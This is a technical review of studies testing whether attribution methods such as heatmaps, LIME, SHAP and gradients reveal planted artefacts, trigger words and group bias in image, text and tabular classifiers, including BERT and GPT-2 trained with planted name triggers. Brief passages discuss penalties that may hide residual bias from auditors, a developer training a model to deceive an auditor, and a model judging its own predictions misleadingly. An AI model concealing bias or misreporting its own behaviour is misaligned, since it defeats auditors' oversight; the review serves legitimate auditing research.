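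All four methods also revealed the apple trees, although the trees filled the background. In EfficientNet, the apple's share of the attribution fell by about 50 percentage points, and no other fruit showed such a clear shift. Without a sound network for comparison, an auditor would have to judge how much attribution an apple should get, which is harder than noticing a ball.

To test the heatmaps, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring patches of each picture with random pixels, one patch after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell on average. In the biased EfficientNet, this lowered the prediction for cats by 0.72 with integrated gradients and 0.67 with LRP, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM, 0.11 for Score-CAM and 0.04 for random patches. Integrated gradients and LRP had evidently found the pixels that mattered to the prediction for cats. The heatmaps for dogs were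 a problem, because replacing the highlighted pixels had practically no effect. The prediction fell by at most 0.01 with every method.

Schaaf and colleagues explain that the network based its decisions almost entirely on the ball. It presumably treated any picture without a ball as a dog. Its heatmaps for dogs still put most of the attribution on the dog, much like those of a sound network. As with the missing watermarks, someone who looked only at the heatmaps for dogs would have had no reason to suspect the network. A simple test, replacing the highlighted pixels and checking whether the prediction changed, would have raised suspicion.

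### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) measured hits and false alarms on the same scale. They used 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five age groups, along with X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, each in only one class, which for the hands was the group just before puberty. They trained five models for each condition, and classed models as reliant on the artefact or sound by how often adding it changed their predictions.

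They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. LIME, SHAP, LRP and DeepLIFT were not among the methods. The measures below are all SSIM scores. A high score is a hit for K-SSD and a bad sign for the other three:

- K-SSD (known spurious signal detection): a reliant model's heatmap of a tagged picture against an ideal map that marks only the tag
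- FAM-GT: a sound model's heatmap of a tagged picture against the same ideal map
- FAM (false alarm measure): a sound model's heatmap against a reliant model's, for the same tagged picture
- CCM (cause-for-concern measure): a sound model's heatmap against a reliant model's, for the same untagged picture

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
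|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

On their own, the K-SSD scores are weak evidence that the four methods find the tag, because sound models, which ignore the tag, also produce heatmaps that resemble the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. An auditor can instead use the gap between the scores for models that rely on the tag and those for sound models, which is 0.21 for integrated gradients and only 0.09 for the gradient. For dog breeds, the gradient scored 0.71 on reliant models and 0.76 on sound ones, so its heatmaps pointed to the tag slightly more when the model did not use it.

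Guided backpropagation has the highest hit scores and the highest false-alarm scores. This fits the 2020 study, in which its heatmaps also barely changed when the researchers reset a network's upper layers.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM scores that the methods would not alert someone who does not know about the tag. This follows for guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only "weak" similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so their heatmaps of sound and reliant models did differ, even on untagged pictures. That difference may still be useless in practice, because two sound models from separate training runs might differ just as much, and the measure includes no such baseline.

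For the blurred background, the K-SSD scores were between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on the other two datasets. The researchers conclude that all four methods fail on blur. An appendix table weakens this result somewhat, because it lists an undefined measure, "SISM-GT", on which the same methods score between 0.49 and 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays. If SISM-GT also measures similarity to the ideal map, as its name suggests, the two tables contradict each other.

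An artefact can be spread out and still be easy to see in a heatmap. The apple trees fill the background, as blur does, but they have leaves, branches and edges that a heatmap can highlight. Blur removes such detail, which may explain its low scores. The two experiments also measured success differently. Schaaf and colleagues measured how much attribution the apple lost compared with a sound network, while the blur test compared the heatmap with an ideal one. A comparison with sound networks might have revealed the blur as well.

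With a method called TCAV, an auditor supplies example pictures of a suspected concept, such as a hospital tag, and measures how strongly a class depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also struggled with blur. The researchers tried to find the concepts automatically by dividing each picture into segments. The tag came out as a separate segment in only a quarter of the examples, and the approach failed for stripes and blur. LIME divides pictures into segments too, so a small or faint artefact could likewise be absorbed into a larger segment.

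### Random heatmaps with high scores

SSIM scores are hard to interpret. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* shows this with invented explanation methods for a network that distinguishes hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted artefact. The ideal method marks the stripe when a network relies on it and the shape otherwise. The random method produces only noise.

| Measure | Ideal method | Random method |
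|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CCM | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| FAM | 0.990 | 0.996 |

On these measures, a method that carries no information scores almost the same as a perfect one. Adebayo and colleagues had defended their use of SSIM by calculating that two random images score below 0.00023, which seems to contradict this.

One possible explanation is the scale of the scores. SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero. For two unrelated patches with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, the formula reduces to

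SSIM = C / (2s² + C)

where C is usually 0.0009 for images with values between 0 and 1. If s is 0.3, the similarity is 0.005. If someone divides both maps by 100, so that s is 0.003, it rises to 0.98, although the maps are as unrelated as before. An SSIM of 0.65 from one study is therefore not comparable with 0.65 from another unless both scaled their heatmaps in the same way.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also showed that two heatmaps can look alike even when their rankings of the pixels by importance are almost unrelated. They compared gradient maps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001.

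### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* replaces the similarity score with a second machine-learning model, a classifier that looks at a heatmap and guesses whether it comes from a reliant or a sound network:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted artefact and 100 that do not.
2. Produce heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, and train the classifier to tell them apart.
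3. Test the classifier on heatmaps of new pictures from the remaining 60 networks.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. The idea comes from information theory, where a perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps. The divergence is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers are not perfect and their loss is hard to estimate, so the researchers use accuracy instead. The random method scores 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

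The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, the only attribution method in the test. The table gives the results on dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes.

| Artefact | All pictures | Artefact's class, with the artefact | Other classes, without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

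Noise was the hardest artefact to detect, but accuracy was still well above chance even though noise has no location that a heatmap could mark. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three artefacts. It was almost as high for images from other classes without the artefact, even though the researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would reveal a biased network.

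This result is compatible with the 2022 study because heatmaps can contain information about a bias without people noticing it. In an experiment with 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues found that participants who had not heard about the artefact did not reliably reject the models that used it.

The classifier also had a great advantage over any auditor because it learned from 140 networks whose status was known, all with the same planted artefact. An auditor usually has one network and no such examples. The classifier also did not have to find the artefact. Training with a stripe might, for instance, make all of a network's heatmaps slightly noisier, and the classifier could then identify the network without locating the stripe. A company that trains many similar networks could build such a detector for artefacts it expects, but it is unclear whether the detector would recognise one that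 nobody planted.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* tries to reveal unexpected artefacts by drawing the heatmap on a training picture instead of the one under examination. To measure how much the training picture influenced the prediction, it calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each of the two pictures, and takes the cosine similarity of these changes. The gradient of this similarity with respect to the training picture's pixels then shows which parts of the picture mattered.

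The advantage is clearest in a small linear model. Suppose the true rule is y = x1 + x2, but x2 is 0 in every training example except one, where the features are (0, c). For a new case (0, t), a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights predicts tc²/(c² + λ). Ordinary attribution assigns the whole prediction to x2, while the new method also identifies the one training example that taught the model to use x2. Similarly, for an untagged picture, the method might show an auditor training pictures with a tag, which no heatmap of the untagged picture could reveal. The researchers report that their method exposes planted patches that conventional attribution misses. It requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

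### Sex as an artefact

Researchers can also plant an artefact by choosing which real pictures to train on, without marking any of them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. Their 10,000 chest X-rays included 4,975 of women with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. They made similarly skewed datasets of faces, in which almost all the women but almost none of the men were blond, and of brain scans, in which most Alzheimer's patients were men. A network can learn to recognise sex in these pictures even where doctors generally cannot, so looking at a heatmap may not be enough to detect the skew.

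Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on more balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. It divides every heatmap into regions, ranks them by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over all the test pictures. It then checks whether the audited network ranks the regions like the sex predictor, beyond what both have in common with the balanced network. The measure is a partial correlation:

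ρ(A,S | B) = (ρAS − ρAB ρSB) / √((1 − ρAB²)(1 − ρSB²))

Here A is the audited network, S the sex predictor and B the balanced network. Suppose the rankings of A and S have a correlation of 0.8. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with B, the partial correlation between A and S, controlling for B, is 0.73, so the audited network probably uses regions that reveal sex. If their correlations with B are 0.9 and 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.15, because the task itself explains most of the similarity.

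With Grad-CAM heatmaps on a 16 × 16 grid, the partial correlation for the skewed networks was 0.96 or 0.85 on faces and 0.91 or 0.79 on chest X-rays, depending on the type of network. It was 0.89 on brain scans, with regions from an anatomical atlas. To check for false alarms, the researchers gradually added more of the missing combinations, such as men with effusion. As the networks became more accurate for the rarer groups, the partial correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and below zero on the faces.

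A common alternative is to test whether a network's internal features predict sex. On chest X-rays, they did so about equally well in a network trained on heavily skewed data (AUC 0.92) and one trained on balanced data (0.91), although the balanced network was far more accurate for the groups that were rare in the skewed data. A network can represent a protected attribute without relying on it, so this test would have raised a false alarm about the balanced network.

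OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. On faces, it highlighted the lower half, away from the hair. On X-rays, the regions were spread over much of the image, and Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may partly explain this.

The researchers then reduced the weight of these regions inside the trained network and raised the weight of those related to the task. On faces, this increased one network's accuracy for its worst-served group from 21% to 75%, while with shuffled maps it stayed at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the map marked something the network relied on. On X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The map may be less accurate on X-rays, or the signs of sex and disease may lie in the same places, in which case adjusting the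 weight of regions cannot separate them.

OSCAR can detect a bias that people cannot see in the images, but only if the auditor already suspects it. The auditor needs to know the sex of the people in the images and has to train two further networks. The images also have to be aligned so that the same region shows the same part of the body in each. Taking the median could hide other patterns, such as a tag that appears in a few unusual X-rays.

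### Results by method and artefact

The table lists the methods each study tested. The hit and false-alarm figures use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same study. None of these experiments tested DeepLIFT.

| Study | Methods tested | Artefact | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | LIME, Kernel SHAP, LRP, integrated gradients, gradient and others | Visible background scene | SSIM of 0.44–0.70 for 13 of 15 methods | Not reported |
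| Zhou and colleagues | GradientSHAP | Watermark, blur, dimming, colour shift, pixel noise | 69% of attribution on 40% of the picture | 31% of attribution elsewhere |
| Zhou and colleagues | LIME, Grad-CAM, gradient, SmoothGrad | Same five artefacts | Worse than GradientSHAP on average | More attribution elsewhere |
| Schaaf and colleagues | LRP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM | Visible ball | 30–80% of attribution on the ball | About 5–10% in sound networks |
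| Schaaf and colleagues | Same four methods | Visible but spread-out apple trees | Apple's share fell by about 50 points in EfficientNet | No comparable shift for other fruits |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Visible tag on hand X-rays | SSIM of 0.65–0.67 | SSIM of 0.46–0.56 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Guided backpropagation | Visible tag on hand X-rays | SSIM of 0.81 | SSIM of 0.61 |
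| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | All four of these methods | Blurred background on hand X-rays | SSIM of 0.13–0.21 | No score against the ideal map |
| *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* | Integrated gradients, read by a classifier | Square, stripe, noise on simple shapes | Accuracy of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.72 | Included in the accuracy |
| Achara and colleagues | Grad-CAM, compared across three networks | Sex in faces and chest X-rays | Partial correlation of 0.79–0.96 | Near or below zero as the data became balanced |

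## Experiments on text classifiers

A planted artefact in a text is a word or phrase with exact boundaries, so it is easier than in an image to check whether an explanation marks it. Researchers can also invent a word that occurs nowhere else, which rules out any legitimate connection with the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built a test on this idea:

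1. Insert invented words such as "#0" and "#1" into copies of real texts, and let the invented word set the label, whatever the text says. The copies make the training set 20% larger.
2. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. Run both models on new texts whose labels depend only on the invented words. The model trained with these words should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
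4. Rank the words of each text by their attribution scores, and check whether the invented words come out on top.

The experiments used three kinds of rule, planted in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. In the simplest, one invented word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the label. The two-word rules imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little. Models trained with the invented words classified at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained without them. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the planted rules.

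The models were BERT and an LSTM. Both represent a word as an embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is several hundred. The gradient gives a value gk for each number. To get one score per word, an analyst can take the average of these values, (1/d) Σ gk, or their L2 norm, √(Σ gk²), which is never negative. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the three datasets.

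| Model and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (average) | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
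| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, was almost perfect for BERT but poor for the LSTM, while gradient × input was much better for the LSTM. Success with one planted word is also weak evidence that a method will work on rules with two. On long film reviews, LIME put 77% of the context rule's words at the top of its ranking for BERT. However, it usually ranked one of the two words high and the other far lower, so an auditor would have had to read down to the 97th word on average to find both.

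Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For ordered pairs in short reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.71 on BERT when the reference input consisted of mask tokens and 0.14 when it consisted of padding tokens. LIME found 67% of single planted words in the Wikipedia comments with 100 altered copies per text, and 98% with 1,000.

Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test SHAP, LRP or DeepLIFT. They used the model trained on the original data only for verifying the artefact. Each method's scores for the invented words in that model would have shown how often it wrongly flags them.

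### Actor names in film reviews

Real artefacts are usually rarer than these and consist of ordinary words. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, replacing the original name in positive reviews with the one planted in negative reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. When 1% contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the name planted in reviews of the opposite class.

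They then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the bad actor's planted name and once with a random name. This comparison penalises false alarms, because a method that gives every name a high score does not separate the two. LIME separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did.

A new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME at keeping the two sets of scores from overlapping, and it left a wider gap between them, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It looks for attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, whose output pushes the model towards one label. It then credits each word with the label information that these heads take from it. It needs one run of the model per review, while LIME used 3,000. The wrong actor lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, but by only 6 when the heads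 were disabled, which is good evidence that the model relied on them. The method may be less useful for other artefacts, because a model can gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, and the full stop would then get the credit.

### Biased predictions in hate-speech detection

In hate-speech detection, the suspect words are often names of social groups. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on comments that mention a race, gender or religion, leaving out comments with slurs. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, and prompted three larger models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to do the same.

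They first measured how much each prediction depends on the group. Let f(x) be the probability the model gives to its predicted class for comment x, and let x(g′) be the same comment with the identity words changed to those of group g′. The individual unfairness of the prediction is

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x(g′)) over the other groups g′ |

Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 50% when it mentions Christians instead and 60% when it mentions Jews. The individual unfairness for the original comment is 70% minus the average of the other two scores, 55%, which is 15 points. Because the formula averages these scores before taking the difference, opposite effects can cancel. If the original comment had scored 60% and the two altered ones 70% and 50%, the result would be 0.

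The explanation supplies a second number, the sensitive token reliance:

R(x) = aj, where j is the identity word with the largest |aj|

Here aj is the attribution score of word j for the predicted class. The fairness correlation is the Pearson correlation between R and IU, computed separately for each group and predicted class. The researchers average the absolute values. A high fairness correlation means that identity words get unusual attribution scores in the comments where changing the group would change the prediction most.

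The table shows results for race on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's output. Its absolute version ignores the direction of the change. The two right-hand columns show results for faithfulness, a separate test.

| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
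|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (absolute) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 | 20.05 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients (L2) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 | 12.33 |
| Gradient (L2) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 | 12.30 |
| DeepLIFT (L2) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.72 | 12.44 |
| Gradient × input (L2) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 | 12.35 |
| Integrated gradients (average) | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 | 14.21 |
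| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 | not tested |
| Gradient × input (average) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 | 9.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 | 11.49 |
| Gradient (average) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 11.41 |
| DeepLIFT (average) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.68 | 10.78 |

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and the L2 versions of the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT worked best for Qwen3-4B. The pattern was similar for the other models, a second dataset and the classification of tweets by sentiment. It also held when the researchers looked for only a few pronouns in the explanations instead of 222 words per gender. The study did not include LIME or LRP.

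These correlations are useful for deciding which predictions to examine first, but they are too weak to judge any one comment. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation in unfairness, and one of 0.32 for 10%. Auditors who have a list of identity words can also replace the words and measure the unfairness directly, which takes one extra run of the model for each group substituted. Occlusion needs a run for every word, and took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.24 seconds for the gradient. Explanations save the most effort on comments that can't be naturally reworded to refer to another group.

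### Why averaging signed scores fails

According to Wang and colleagues, the averaged versions did poorly because they have to determine whether a word pushed the model towards its prediction or away from it. The L2 norm ignores this direction. Determining it can cause problems in two places.

Averaging the scores within a word's embedding can cancel out positive and negative scores. If an embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 3 and −3, their average would be 0 and their L2 norm 4.2. The average gradient also has no clear meaning, because it measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which does not correspond to replacing the word with another.

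Positive and negative scores can also cancel across comments. Suppose the identity word scores 0.4 in one comment, −0.4 in another and 0 in two more, and the individual unfairness for those four comments is 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. The signed scores have a correlation of 0 with unfairness, while their absolute values have a correlation of 1.

The results for Occlusion suggest that cancellation within the word matters more. Occlusion removes the whole word, so it has no embedding scores to combine. Ignoring the sign of its scores raised the correlation only from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and slightly lowered it on Qwen3-4B. DeepLIFT's average is harder to explain, since its scores within a word should add up to that word's contribution. As in LSTMs, though, they may not add up in BERT and Qwen, because these models multiply activations together in every layer.

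Like saliency maps, the L2 versions don't show whether the word "Muslim" made the model more or less likely to call a comment toxic. Replacing the word in a few flagged comments would show which.

### Comparing models, and models trained to ignore identity words

A company might want to use explanations to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked the standard version of each model against versions modified in various ways to reduce bias, using the average size of R. No attribution method reliably picked the fairest model. Measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments worked better, and ranked the prompted models perfectly. Neither approach could predict which model would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups.

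The researchers suggest that remedies for bias also change the scale of the attributions. If one model's scores are all a tenth of another's, it looks ten times fairer, even if both models treat the groups the same way. Scale does not matter within a single model, because dividing all the scores by ten does not change their correlation with unfairness.

The same point helps to explain another result. The researchers trained versions of BERT with an added penalty on the scores of identity words:

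L = L(task) + α L(debias)

L(debias) is the average reliance on these words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced several measures of bias, but it could also have hidden the remaining bias. Occlusion and the L2 versions of gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT still detected biased predictions about race in these models. Integrated gradients became less reliable when the penalty used gradients, and attention weights became much less useful, especially when the penalty used attention.

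Dimanov and colleagues were more pessimistic in an earlier study, probably because they looked only at the size of the scores. The new result is reassuring for developers who use such penalties in good faith. It is weaker evidence about a developer who trains a model specifically to deceive an auditor, because the researchers used the penalty, and chose its strength, to make predictions fairer.

### Attribution scores against a language model as judge

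As a possibly simpler alternative to computing attributions, Wang and colleagues asked a language model whether predictions were biased. They tested 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B about comments that mention race. The table gives the average individual unfairness, in percentage points.

| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Unfairness, flagged | Unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
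| Top half by gradient (L2) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges the prediction | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B picks five key words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-4B judges its own prediction | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |

In the rows where a model picks key words, the researchers flagged a prediction if an identity word was among them. The half of predictions with the highest gradient scores contained 98% of the measured unfairness. GPT-OSS-120B judged only a tenth of predictions to be biased, and these contained 17% of the unfairness. A better comparison would have used the 399 predictions with the highest gradient scores. When Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, the ones it flagged were much fairer than the rest, so its judgement was misleading.

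The gap between 5.02 and 0.09 may partly reflect the model's confidence. If changing a word shifts the log odds by 0.4, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, but one of 99.9% only becomes 99.93%. The gradient of the probability also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the scores come from probabilities, confident predictions will have both low scores and low unfairness, even when the identity word shifts their log odds as much as it does for uncertain predictions. Ranking the predictions by the model's uncertainty alone would show how much the gradient of the identity word adds.

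### Faithful explanations that miss bias

Researchers often choose an explanation method by its faithfulness, or how well its scores reflect what the model computes. Comprehensiveness, a common measure of faithfulness, is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring words. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful a method is and how well it detects bias. DecompX, a method that tracks each word's contribution through the layers, had the best comprehensiveness on BERT but a fairness correlation of only 0.40. The absolute version of Occlusion had the best fairness correlation and almost the worst comprehensiveness.

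This is partly because comprehensiveness favors signed scores. An unsigned method also gives high ranks to words that count against the prediction, and removing those words raises the probability again. The researchers also note that faithfulness tests cover every word in the comment, while bias detection depends only on the identity words, and that the tests remove words, while individual unfairness compares one group with another.

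Suppose a model treats any mention of race as a sign of toxicity, whether the comment says "black" or "white". Removing the word changes the output greatly, but replacing it with the other word does not change the output at all. A high attribution score then correctly indicates that the model relies on the word, even though it counts as an error in the fairness correlation. Auditors should therefore decide whether they are concerned about reliance on identity words or unequal treatment of groups before using these results to choose a method.

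### Searching without a list of suspect words

Sensitive token reliance works only for words that someone has listed in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their automatic search for suspicious patterns to Civil Comments. A language model, given no information about groups, proposed patterns as small programs that return true or false for each comment. Statistical tests then selected ten that were associated with toxicity. Six of these contained identity terms, and they covered all eight groups that annotators had marked in the dataset except men and women. A simpler search for single words associated with the label returned only insults.

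The researchers then rewrote comments to remove the patterns, as they had with the sentence pairs in MNLI, and the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa changed. They often had to remove several patterns at once, so the change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. When they removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a clear effect on BERT. The search cannot find a bias in topic or style that no such program can express, but it could supply the list of words that attribution methods need.

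### Preferences of the methods themselves

An attribution method may also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model has learned, and an auditor could mistake this for model bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens. In one dataset, the tokens were all full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level, so over many sequences the top attribution score should fall equally often on every position.

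The Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, measured the departure from an even spread. For the full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where its top scores clustered at the start of the sequence. LIME's distances were 0.23 on BERT and 0.07 on ModernBERT. On ModernBERT, integrated gradients showed a weaker preference for position but tended to rank full stops above commas. Across the datasets, ModernBERT's explanations mostly showed weaker preferences for position than BERT's and stronger preferences for particular tokens.

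A method could give the word "Muslims" a high score because it is the first word of a comment. The model may be partly responsible, since pre-training or the random starting weights can make it more sensitive to some positions. But the methods gave different results for the same trained models, so at least some of the preference for certain positions comes from the methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two standard measures of faithfulness, were close to 0 for all six methods and did not reveal the problem with the plain gradient.

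The preferences were weaker when the models had a real pattern to learn. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly, and presented the same three sentences in every possible order. BERT's top scores fell slightly more often on the last sentence, while ModernBERT's were mostly close to evenly spread. This may be why the gradient did so well on planted words in BERT. A strong artefact outweighs the method's preferences, and false alarms are more likely when no single word matters much. A simple way to check for a false alarm is to put a neutral word in the same position, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with random names.

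Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most skewed. But methods that agree can still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from inside a language model. Among methods that agreed strongly, the rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects of switching features off or amplifying them.

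### Generative language models

Most of these experiments use models with fixed labels, and there is less evidence for models that write text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score each word of a prompt by the size of the gradient of a chosen next word, much like the L2 versions above. In an example with Llama 3.2, they traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The scores are unsigned and the example has no control, so it illustrates a possible political bias without measuring it. Replacing the place names and comparing the probabilities of "liberal" and "conservative" would be a stronger test.

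Sampling is also a difficulty for methods such as LIME and SHAP, because they must run the model again for every altered prompt. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules with trigger words and tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a version of SHAP that works on log odds. In one test, LIME's ranking from the fewest altered inputs correlated at only 0.62 with its ranking from 1,024 altered inputs. Using log odds helped mainly with pairs of words that act together and made little difference for single triggers.

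Attribution methods have as much trouble detecting missing words as missing watermarks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared pairs of texts that differed only in one expression of sentiment. The attributions located inserted expressions with an AUC of 0.79, but deleted ones with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Attributions may therefore fail to show that a model rejected a job application because it lacked a certain phrase.

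## Attribution scores and group disparities in tabular data

In a table, a protected attribute such as sex often has its own column, so an auditor can read its attribution score directly. That score is not a reliable measure of discrimination, because a model can have a high score and still make favourable decisions at equal rates across groups, or have a low score and make them at unequal rates. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) explicitly treats the score as such a measure, equating demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions) with a negligible average size of the protected attribute's SHAP values.

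### Sex and income in three datasets

Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data came from Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and from 2023 census data on 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. They treated a prediction of high income as the favourable decision.

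They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. DiCE produces counterfactuals, the smallest changes to a person's features that would reverse the model's decision. For LIME and SHAP, they took 100 people of each sex with a favourable decision (50 in Louisiana) and subtracted the women's average score for sex from the men's. For DiCE, they took people with an unfavourable decision and compared how often the counterfactual changed their sex. They also retrained each model without the sex column.

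| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable decisions, men minus women | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| LIME difference for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| SHAP difference for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| DiCE difference for sex, percentage points | 43 | 10 | 16 |
| Gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Fall in the gap | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |

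All three methods correctly indicate that sex works in men's favour, but they rank the datasets differently. LIME's ranking matches the order of the total gap (Louisiana, Adult, California). SHAP's matches the order of how much the gap falls when sex is removed (Louisiana, California, Adult), and DiCE's matches neither. An auditor who saw only the SHAP score of 0.014 on Adult could conclude that the model was nearly fair, while one who saw only the LIME score could wrongly expect deleting the sex column to remove most of the gap.

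Papanikou and colleagues do not point out this pattern, and three datasets are too few to establish it. A random ranking of three datasets would match a given order one time in six. The same two orders hold for the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, but those gaps come from the same models, so they add little evidence. The results for race can't test the pattern, because the total gap and the fall rank the datasets in the same order.

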